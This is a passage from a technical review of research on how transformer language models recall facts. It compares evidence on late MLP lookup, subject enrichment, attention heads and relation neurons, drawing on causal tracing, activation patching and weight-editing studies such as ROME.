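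The errors fit this reading. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries. In these cases the top word usually remained the country, but sometimes became an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the model had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals.

The intervention also worked only with the vector inserted at several layers. Inserting it at any single layer from 18 onwards raised the capital by a similar amount, but not to the top of the ranking. In the original run, the MLPs probably push the state in much the same direction over several layers, so layer 19 would be where the answer first overtakes the subject, not where a single lookup happens. In GPT-J, the capitalisation vector worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and past tenses had weaker effects.

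### Recall from memory and copying from the prompt

Merullo and colleagues also compared questions whose answers the model has to recall with questions whose answers are in the prompt. When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw before asking for it, GPT-2 medium skipped the first stage. "Poland" was never the top word, and "Warsaw" was the top word from layer 16.

They then removed MLPs, starting from the last layer and working down. Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 MLPs cut accuracy on the colour task by 73 points, to 1%, when the model had to supply the capital letter itself. Accuracy fell by only 17 points when the worked example used lower case, so that the model could copy the word as it stood. The prompts differed by a single character. The pattern held across the six models and for capital cities.

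This is strong evidence that models depend on late MLPs more when the answer isn't in the prompt. It is consistent with Dai and colleagues' view of the general role of these layers, but it doesn't favour a lookup over a shift, because removing the top third of a network's MLPs would damage recall whether they stored Poland's capital or only moved the state from countries to capitals.

This view may be compatible with subject enrichment. Merullo and colleagues speculated that the same attention heads might copy whatever information is at the subject. If early layers have already added the right attribute, the heads carry the answer to the final position. If not, they carry the bare subject, and a late MLP has to apply the relation. The two-stage pattern would then be a fallback for when enrichment has not made the answer available.

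The pattern was also absent for many common relations. Merullo and colleagues tried six further tasks, three of which were not one-to-one. GPT-2 medium gave the correct nationality for 73.2% of names and the correct official language for 71.2% of countries, but the subject did not become prominent before the answer in either task, or in the task on categories of animals.

These relations are difficult for a fixed vector. If adding the same vector led exactly from "Argentina" to "Spanish" and from "Mexico" to "Spanish", the two countries would need the same representation. Most relations in datasets such as ParaRel are many-to-one like this, since many people share a birthplace, an employer or an occupation. The model must retrieve such facts in some other way, so the capital-city result doesn't describe factual recall in general.

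### Separating the parts of an MLP's output

Merullo and colleagues left open how the subject reaches the final position and what exactly the MLP adds. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied both questions in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, mainly using GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Their 225 prompts combined 15 countries with 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", and contained no worked examples. The country became prominent at the final position in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10.

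To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about the particular country, and measured the effect on the capital's final score. Head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10 had the largest positive effects. Both attend mostly to the country's name and copy it to the final position.

Head 8 also does part of the conversion to the capital. When Lv and colleagues applied the head's copying weights to the state at the country's name and decoded the result, the correct capital was among the top five words. Some capitals appeared even when the input was only the country's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it. Some of the association between countries and capitals is therefore in an attention head's weights, not in an MLP. The head was inactive on questions about which company made a product, so it seems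 specialised for countries.

After layer 9, the country was still more probable than the capital. The MLP in layer 10 reversed this order, but when Lv and colleagues decoded its output by itself, both words had a probability of about zero. An extraction event requires the answer to be the top-ranked word in a layer's update, so a search for extraction events would miss this MLP.

They suspected that the MLP's output mixed two things: adjustments to what the heads had written, and something new. To separate them, they approximated the output $m$ as a weighted sum:

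$$m \approx b + \sum_{h} w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, and $r$ is the state that entered the layer. Each weight $w$ is a single number, positive if the MLP strengthens that input and negative if it partly cancels it. The term $b$ is a vector that is the same for every prompt. They fitted the weights and $b$ to the MLP's actual outputs by gradient descent.

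In layer 9, only three weights were positive. The largest, at 0.08, belonged to head 8, which brings in the country, so the MLP slightly strengthens that head while damping most of the others. For layer 10, Lv and colleagues projected the constant vector $b$ onto the plane spanned by the output vectors for a country and its capital. The cosine similarity between this projection and the direction from country to capital was 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the MLP's full output. They concluded that the MLP applies the relation by adding a component that turns the state away from the country and towards the capital.

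The approximation fit well, with a typical error of about 1% of the length of the MLP's output. A version of the model that used the approximation in place of its MLPs gave the correct capital almost the same average score. The cosine similarity of 0.946 needs more caution, because a cosine ignores length and so doesn't show how much of $b$ lies in the plane. A random direction in the plane would also match that closely about one time in ten. Results in other models make chance a less likely explanation, with similarities of 0.821 in GPT-2 large, 0.661 in GPT-2 medium, and 0.882 and 0.772 in two layers of Llama-2 7B. On questions about products and their makers, the similarity in GPT-2 small was 0.635.

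Since $b$ is the same for all 15 countries, it can't contain information about which capital belongs to which country. Lv and colleagues thus reached much the same result by regression as Merullo and colleagues had by moving vectors between prompts. In GPT-2, the late MLP adds a general shift from countries to capitals, and the information that selects Paris or Ottawa comes from attention or from the state already present.

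Lv and colleagues also tested prompts that put the country first, as in "X's capital is". The same heads mattered, the capital still overtook the country in layer 10, and the similarity for $b$ was 0.944. However, the country's probability after layer 9 was only 5%, compared with about 50% for the original wording, and the most probable word was "located". Adding worked examples removed the difference. The late shift therefore doesn't depend on the model reading "capital" before the country.

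The mechanism did not carry over cleanly to OPT-1.3B. When the model was prompted for the capital of England, the layer 20 MLP pushed the state from "England" towards "not", a safe continuation of "the capital of England is". The similarity was 0.778 for that direction and only 0.1 for the direction from England to London. Lv and colleagues describe a small rise in London's probability as a by-product of England's decline, but in the probabilities they report, London falls from 4.17% to 3.21% and England rises. Either way, this MLP isn't applying a capital function, and they concluded that each case needs separate analysis.

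Lv and colleagues also corrected the account of the last stage. Merullo and colleagues had tracked the rank of each word, and the answer does stay near the top, but its probability drops sharply in the last layers. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, most heads attend to the first token and add common words such as "the" and "and". The MLP then pushes the state towards an average of the vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs. Lv and colleagues suggest that this protects the model from large losses when it is confidently wrong. Undoing both effects raised the answer's average probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. Neighbouring MLPs at the same position can therefore have opposite effects on the answer, which is a reason not to treat the late MLPs as a single store.

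### Neurons that respond to a relation

Both studies looked at the output of whole MLP layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, asked whether individual neurons respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 on 12 relations with more than 300 facts each, including a company's chief executive, a landmark's country and a star's constellation. They used prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and kept only those the model answered correctly.

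Liu and colleagues define a neuron more broadly than usual. In Llama-2, each hidden unit's activation is the product of two numbers, which come from separate weight matrices. The researchers counted both numbers as neurons, along with each entry in the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. By this definition, the 7B model has 835,584 MLP neurons, about a sixth of which are entries in an output vector.

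For each relation, they collected the prompts about it and four times as many about other relations. They scored every neuron by average precision, which measures how well its activation separates the two groups. To compute this score, they sorted the prompts by the neuron's activation. At each prompt about the target relation, they calculated the share of prompts up to that point that were about the relation. They then averaged these shares.

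Suppose there are ten prompts, two of them about chief executives, and the neuron ranks those two first and third. The precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A perfect neuron scores 1, and in a large sample a neuron that does not respond to the relation scores about 0.2, the proportion of target prompts. Unlike the attribution score of Dai and colleagues, this measure does not use the answer's probability. A neuron can therefore score highly without affecting the answer, and the later intervention tests whether it does affect it.

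Liu and colleagues selected the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons for each relation, about 0.36% of the MLP neurons in the 7B model. They set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects had not been used to select neurons for that relation. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons, averaged over ten draws, made little difference. Because the test subjects were new, the drop can't come from neurons selected for responding to particular subjects.

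They described three properties of the neurons.

**Cumulativity** means that silencing more neurons makes the model lose more facts. The size of the effect varied by relation. Silencing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from about 80% to 50%, but the model still correctly answered about 20% of the questions on people's occupations with 50,000 silenced. To check that the neurons act together, Liu and colleagues found 103 prompts that the 7B model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons silenced but not with 3,000. When they silenced only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of the 103 prompts. Most of the failures therefore required silencing the whole group, as one would expect if neurons can partly compensate for each other.

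Facts that survived also tended to be more common in text. Liu and colleagues counted documents that mention both the subject and the answer in Dolma, an open collection of training text, because Llama-2's training data isn't public. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11).

**Versatility** means that relations share neurons. In the 7B model, the sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though many of the same celebrities appear in both sets of prompts. Occupation and sporting position shared 297, while two random sets of that size would share about 11. Silencing the neurons for constellations also lowered accuracy on the continents of landmarks, perhaps because both concern location. The neurons were identified with English prompts, but silencing them usually lowered accuracy in German,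 Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too. One exception was in the 13B model, where silencing the neurons for a landmark's country wiped out accuracy on that relation in English but not in German.

**Interference** means that silencing the neurons for one relation can improve a model's accuracy on another. In the 7B model, accuracy at naming people's mothers rose when Liu and colleagues silenced the neurons for any of five other relations. The effects varied with the model. Silencing the neurons for a landmark's country helped the 7B model name its continent but made the 13B model worse at it.

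The study gives good evidence that some neurons matter more for one relation than for others, but much weaker evidence about where or how the model retrieves a fact. Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the prompt, so a neuron that fires only at the word "CEO" could score as highly as one that fires at the final position. Silencing it could then stop the model from processing the question correctly without affecting the facts it stores about chief executives. Most of the neurons were also in the middle layers, earlier than expected if the lookup happens late.

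The prompts also allow other explanations. The held-out questions had new subjects but the same wording, and every question about a chief executive had a company as its subject and a person as its answer. The results in other languages make an explanation based only on wording less likely. Liu and colleagues also tested for subject types by using neutral prompts like "Lincoln has a" to find neurons that respond to concepts such as "company". The neurons for a company's chief executive overlapped with those for companies, but most neurons belonged to only one of the two groups.

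Disabling a component that the model needed for every fact about a relation would reduce accuracy on that relation to zero, but accuracy seldom fell that far. Across both models, disabling 3,000 neurons had this effect only for the countries of landmarks in the 13B model. The neurons' influence differs from fact to fact, which suggests that the relation is spread over many components and that the model can recall some facts without most of them.

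### Tracing the relation's words

A separate team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, examined each token position separately. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that earlier researchers had applied mainly to the subject. The method starts with a normal run, such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", and saves all the internal states. In a second run, it adds random noise to the embeddings of the relation's words, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. In a third run, it keeps the noise but restores one saved output at one position. The effect of that output is

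$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one output restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

Averaged over layers, the last token of the relation, which in these prompts is also the final position, stood far above the rest. The figures are in percentage points:

| Restored position | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
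| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token after the subject | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

In GPT2-XL, the MLPs with large effects were in the early to middle-late layers. The pattern was much weaker in Llama-2, where restoring a single output at the final position recovered hardly any of the lost probability. The comparison is also biased towards the final position, because the model predicts the answer from there. In every account of recall, the relation reaches this position, so the result is consistent with reading by attention as well as with a late lookup.

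*Relation Also Knows* examines what the MLPs build up at the final position. The team collected 200 possible answers for each relation from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured how many of the 50 top-ranked words at the final position were on the list. In GPT2-XL, this share rose from the first layer until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking the MLPs at this position reduced the share far more than blocking attention did. The correct answer moved up the rankings as the share rose, and the team concluded that the model collects answers suited to the relation and then extracts the right one.

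One of their examples shows how general the collected answers can be. The prompt, about an Indonesian footballer, was "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of". After layer 35, the ten highest-ranked words included English, Arabic, Spanish, Sanskrit, Hindi and Italian, but not yet Indonesian, the correct answer.

The team also tested their account by editing facts. ROME, a widely used editing method, changes an MLP's weights at the last subject position. It often changes other facts about the same subject too. After ROME taught GPT2-XL that Lionel Messi's native language was Chinese, the model said that he played for Shanghai Shenhua. The team's own method, RETS, instead edits layer 36 at the last relation token. It also includes a constraint meant to protect other subjects. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better:

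| GPT2-XL | Edit succeeds | Holds in paraphrases | Other subjects unchanged | Subject's other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (at the subject) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS (at the relation) | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

An edit at the subject also affects the subject's other relations, while an unconstrained edit at the relation also affects other subjects. For example, using the second kind of edit to change Canada's capital might also change France's.

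The inputs to the edited MLP help explain this. Their average similarity was 0.54 for prompts with the same relation but different subjects, and only 0.39 for prompts that state the same fact in different words. The state at this point seems to reflect the relation and its wording more strongly than the particular fact. It must still contain some information about the subject, because otherwise the constraint could not have raised the score for other subjects from 35.1 to 68.6. A late MLP could therefore look up a single fact here, but it would have to distinguish between quite similar inputs.

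### How the relation reaches the final position

For a late MLP to look up a fact, the relation has to be available before that MLP acts. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared how clearly the relation appears in different parts of the network. They studied three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence with the subject and answer blanked out and asked it to fill in the blanks. Just before the model produced the answer, they recorded its internal signals and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums, to identify the relation from them.

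In each test, the probe had to choose among five relations after seeing five examples of each, so guessing would give 20%. The table reports accuracy:

| What the probe reads | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of individual attention heads | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| The same outputs after passing through the MLP | 90.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
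| Full state at the attention layer | 83.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| Full state at the MLP | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| Only what heads bring from the subject's last token | 65.0% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |

Keeping the heads separate gave the best results, and passing their outputs through the MLP did not help. The relation is already easy to read from the attention output. Most of the signal comes from words other than the subject, although the subject alone gives a useful hint, since a star is more likely than a politician to have a constellation.

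The advantage of individual heads depends on the number of examples. With one example per relation, the probe on the 1B model reached 38.9% from individual heads and 70.9% from the full MLP state. One example is probably not enough to pick out 3,000 useful signals. Results also varied greatly between relations when Popovič and Färber made the test harder, with 16 relations to choose from. For the 8B model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.2% for constellations but 40.7% for spouses.

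These results weaken the inference that neurons that respond to a relation also apply it. An MLP neuron may respond simply because attention has just delivered information about the relation, so its response alone doesn't show that it computes anything. Probes have a similar limit, because they can detect information that the model never uses. Popovič and Färber note that their own method, which traces predictions to heads and words, explains the probe's decision and not the model's computation.

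### Swapping weights in the late MLPs

Most of these experiments change or read the signals inside a model. Nief and colleagues changed the weights, which comes closer to testing where training stored the knowledge. Studying facts learned through finetuning, they copied weights from one model into another for chosen components and token positions. One source model was trained on text of the same form as the test but without the relation being tested, and another was trained on that relation.

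The pathway at the last token could use attention weights from the model that had never seen the relation, but it needed final-layer MLP weights from the model trained on it. Attention seems to learn a general routine for this kind of text, such as which name to read from, while the late MLPs learn what is specific to the relation. This supports late retrieval more directly than a vector that works for every country, because the result depended on training on the relation.

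Nief and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on the last word of the prompt. The final token of a film headline ending in "stars in" is part of the relation, so they wrote questions that end in a word unrelated to it. The effect still appeared at the last token. The position where the model makes its prediction therefore seems to matter more than the word there.

Their models learned these facts in a short period of finetuning, whereas pretraining exposes a model to a fact such as Canada's capital many times and in many contexts. The two kinds of training may store facts in different places.

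## The view that facts are gathered at the subject and read out by attention

The main alternative to late lookup is recall at the subject, the other pathway that Nief and colleagues found. On this account, MLP layers retrieve facts about Canada at the word "Canada", and attention later carries the right one to the final position. The late MLPs may refine the answer, but they aren't needed to retrieve it.

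### Causal tracing and its two sites

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied causal tracing to the subject. They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle, and added noise to the subject. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored a single hidden state. Liu, Liu and colleagues later used the same method on the relation's words.

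Restoring states at the final position in the last layers had a large effect, as expected. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last subject token also had a large effect, which was a new finding. Restoring the state after layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss.

Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the final position, attention had the larger effect, peaking at about 8 points around layer 32 of 48. Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a state that identifies the subject and adds stored properties of that subject, and that attention in the higher layers then copies this information to the final position. They conjectured that any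 middle MLP layer could store any given fact.

In a further test, they restored a state at the subject but kept the MLP outputs at that position fixed to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, as one would expect if the model can use the identity of the Space Needle only after later MLPs have acted on it. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because they already contained what the MLPs add. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

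The size of the MLP peak depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. They used 145 pairs of prompts. The peak near layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that noise produces internal states that don't occur in ordinary use, though they do not call the original result an illusion.

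Another possible reason for the gap is that noise hides what kind of thing the subject is, whereas swapping in the Colosseum keeps the subject a landmark in a city. Restoring the MLP outputs after noise could therefore bring back "this is a landmark" as well as "this is in Paris". If so, part of the peak reflects general information about the subject, and some of the doubts about knowledge neurons also apply to the early site.

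The decisive token can come before the last token of the subject. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the important lookup happened at "Windows", and in one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" made little difference.

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by editing. Their method, ROME, treats the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's average activation pattern at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is a vector optimised to make the model give the new answer. ROME then makes the smallest change to the matrix, weighted to protect other memories, that satisfies

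$$\hat{W} k_* = v_*$$

When used to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases. Editing the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues did so in 28.7%, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. ROME's edits generalised best when made at the last subject token, around layer 18, which matches the causal traces.

This is good evidence that an answer can enter the computation at the subject, but weaker evidence that the old fact was there, because the method optimises $v_*$ to produce the new answer whatever the layer contained before. As Geva and colleagues pointed out, researchers have also changed facts by editing weights where localisation methods do not find those facts.

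### The relation arrives before the subject

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer. In 2023, Geva and colleagues studied how the information moves in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They blocked the final position from attending to chosen tokens across windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information from the relation first and from the subject later. By then its state can act as a query, such as a query for a capital, that determines what attention reads from "Canada".

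These percentages are partly inflated because, in GPT-type models, blocking attention to the first token of a prompt lowers the answer's probability a lot, whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, so their order is better established than their size.

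### What accumulates at the subject

If attention reads a fact from the subject's state, that state should contain the fact. To test this, Geva and colleagues projected the state at the last subject token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-ranked words. For each subject, they collected about 1,100 words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, leaving out common words. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 words that are in this collection.

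The attributes rate rose through the layers to almost 50%, well above the rate at other positions. In GPT-2 XL, the top words for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron", "suit" and "Stark". Some of this information was already in the token embeddings. The best single token embedding in a subject's name had an average attributes rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

They then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence for subject enrichment, and it places enrichment in lower layers than the middle ones Meng and colleagues emphasised.

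However, the attributes rate measures how closely the words relate to the subject, and related words need not be facts about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The individual MLP neurons that contributed most were even broader. For the English footballer Mark Walters, one neuron's output vector promoted "striker" and "midfielder" along with "touchdowns" and "rebounds", so this neuron adds the topic of sport. A model could build a specific fact from many such topics, but the attributes rate alone doesn't show that it does.

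In a more direct test, attention in later layers read the subject's state from an earlier layer instead of its current state. The share of prompts with an extraction event fell by up to 50%. Extraction therefore depends on processing at the subject, whether that processing adds the answer or only makes the subject easier to identify.

### Extraction at the final position

Geva and colleagues counted the share of prompts with at least one extraction event, where a layer's update already ranks the answer first:

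| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, reading all tokens | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, blocked from the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, blocked from all other tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, reading only the last subject token and the final position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLPs at the final position | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention extracts the answer about twice as often as the MLPs do, usually in more than one layer. It does more than copy the top-ranked word from the subject's state. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked first in attention's update, but its average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens.

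Extraction falls by more than half when attention cannot read the subject. Some of the remaining answers may be guessable from the relation, and information about the subject may have reached the final position through other tokens.

The figures for MLPs are harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues report that MLPs extracted the answer in 31.3% of prompts, that "for 17.4% of these examples" attention had extracted it earlier, and that for "another 10.2%" attention did not extract it at all. Read literally, these are shares of the 31.3%, so MLPs would be the only extractors in about 3% of all prompts, and in nearly three-quarters of the MLP cases attention would have extracted the answer, but not before the MLPs did. That is hard to believe, because attention extracts far more often and acts before the MLP within each layer of GPT-2 XL.

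The figures make more sense as shares of all prompts, because they then add up to 27.6%, most of the 31.3%. The rest would be a few prompts in which attention extracted the answer after the MLP. The paper does not make clear which reading is right.

On the more plausible reading, attention did not extract the answer in 31.8% of prompts. MLPs extracted it in about a third of these prompts, and also in about a third of the prompts where attention had extracted it. If late MLPs only repeated what attention had extracted, we would expect MLP extraction to be more common in the second group.

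The 10.2% could be cases of query-dependent retrieval by a late MLP, or cases where attention brings the answer as its second- or third-ranked word and an MLP moves it to the top. An extraction event can't distinguish the two. In a further 21.6% of prompts, neither attention nor an MLP produced the answer as its top word, so the model must have assembled it from smaller contributions.

Theoretical work also shows that a transformer can store facts in the subject's representation and still use a late MLP to select the answer, so a rich subject state does not prove that attention does the selecting. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs small transformers in which the subject's embedding contains its answers for every relation. In one version, each relation has an attention head that copies out only that relation's answer. In another, uniform attention mixes the subject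 and relation, and an MLP selects the answer. Both give the right answer, but the constructions don't show which method trained models use.

When a fact depends on a date, trained models may use both the subject position and the final-position MLPs. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Copying the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the second's, while the scores of answers from other years hardly changed. In a parallel route, the final position attended to the year itself, and the upper MLPs turned that information into a preference for the right answer. The effects of the two routes were additive, and both contributed on most prompts.

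This result suggests that enrichment doesn't simply give each subject a fixed list of attributes. The year came before the name in these prompts, so the subject's state could already depend on it. A change of year learned from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the model had not simply added a general marker for 2010 to Ronaldo's state.

### Facts in the weights of attention heads

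Attention may also hold some facts itself, as Lv and colleagues found for capitals in GPT-2 small. Researchers can turn a head's copying weights into a table of scores for pairs of words:

$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

Here $E$ contains the embeddings of all tokens, $W_{VO}$ is the matrix through which the head transforms what it reads, and $U$ is the output matrix. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it reads "France". Computing this entry doesn't require running the model on any text.

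Geva and colleagues used a version of this table with $E$ in place of $U$. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten highest-scoring words for one of the subject's tokens. These pairs of subject token and answer were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One frequently used head contained pairs such as (Finland, Finnish) and (Chicago, Illinois).

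In these cases, the MLPs at the subject might not need to retrieve the answer first, because the head's own weights link the subject's tokens to it. However, the link is sometimes a good guess based on the name rather than a fact about the subject. For the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, one head connected the token "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". The head would also promote "Amsterdam" for many other people with "van" in their names.

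Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to 20 relations and six models. For each relation, they collected pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score was the share of pairs in which the second word was among the head's top 10 outputs for the first, or its top 25 in the Llama-3.1 models. They counted a head as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15%.

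They then removed the highest-scoring heads and tested the model on ordinary prompts. The table shows Pythia 12B's accuracy on two relations and, for comparison, its accuracy after the removal of the same number of random heads:

| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

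When Elhelo and Geva removed these heads, accuracy on other tasks barely changed, so the weights identify heads that the model depends on for a particular relation. But they removed up to 150 heads, and many heads implemented a relation to different degrees, so the result doesn't suggest that a few heads store the capitals. Removing heads that read from a country's tokens also stops information about the country from reaching late MLPs. The loss of accuracy shows that the relation needs attention, but a model that relied on both attention and late lookup would lose accuracy too.

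The effects were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models. The method also covers only what a head writes and ignores the weights that determine where it reads. It can describe only relations between single tokens, although its scores also agreed with the heads' behaviour on longer names. Agreement was weaker for some kinds of fact. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the head's output was 0.85 for capitals but about 0.45 for the locations of works.

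### Other model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from four families, with 100 facts per model.

In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered the answer best, as in the earlier work. Early attention had a larger effect in the Qwen models than in the GPT models. The same was true of the models DeepSeek built by training Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model, while DeepSeek's LLaMA-based models behaved like LLaMA.

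Choe and colleagues then removed five layers' outputs at the subject at a time and measured a version of the attributes rate that also counts close synonyms. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rate fell most when they removed early MLPs. In most Qwen models, there was a marked fall when they removed early attention. But a second test, in which they restored the subject's state and then disabled a component in the layer where its effect was most concentrated, gave a different picture. The last two columns show how much of the restoring effect disappeared:

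| Model | Early component that matters in the removal test | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues trust the removal test more, because information can travel through other attention layers when a researcher disables one. The results also fit an account in which early attention assembles the subject at its last token and the MLPs then retrieve its attributes, so removing attention would leave the MLPs with an incomplete name. But the difference between the families remained when they repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, which need no assembly.

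Models within the same family also differ. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B the clear drop in the attributes rate came from removing early attention. MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary did not explain the pattern. The claim that early MLPs store the facts therefore doesn't describe language models in general. The broader claim that much of the processing happens early and at the subject holds up better across the 17 models.

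Even within one model, a fact may have no single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that the subject's state must pass through for the model to answer correctly. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They froze the subject's state after a given layer and fed that state to all later layers. On average, the models still answered correctly when they froze the state after about layer 5 in LLaMA or layer 8 in Qwen.

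They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. They fed all other layers the states of a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. The average path had about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as one, and 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of facts in each model, they found a second, deeper path that also worked. They concluded that the idea that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is simplistic. They could not tell whether the models normally use the second paths.

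The early freezing point supports the view that the subject is important, but it doesn't show where the model retrieves the fact. A frozen state that still leads to "German" for Merkel's mother tongue might contain "German", or it might only identify Merkel well enough for a later component at the final position to look up the language. Most of the prompts also stated the relation before the subject, so the model could have used the relation while it processed the name. The freezing experiment therefore can't distinguish early retrieval of many attributes from early retrieval of only the one the prompt asks for.

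## The view that the neurons track token patterns

Dai et al. and Meng et al. place recall at different positions, but both hold that MLP weights store facts. Niu et al. (2024) treat the two accounts as versions of one "knowledge neuron thesis" and call it an oversimplification. They argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns", regularities about which words go with which, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

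"What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?" argues that the method for finding fact neurons finds grammar neurons just as easily, and that changing the neurons rarely changes the model's answer. It also argues that successful edits do not carry over to other ways of stating the same fact, though a change in knowledge should.

### Neurons for singular and plural

Grammar provides a more clearly defined wrong answer to test against than a fact such as Canada's capital, for which any other city would be false. Niu and colleagues used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one feature, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They masked the determiner ("those" or "that") and asked BERT to fill the blank. Compared with a factual prompt, the noun replaces the subject, agreement in number replaces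 the relation, and the determiner is the answer.

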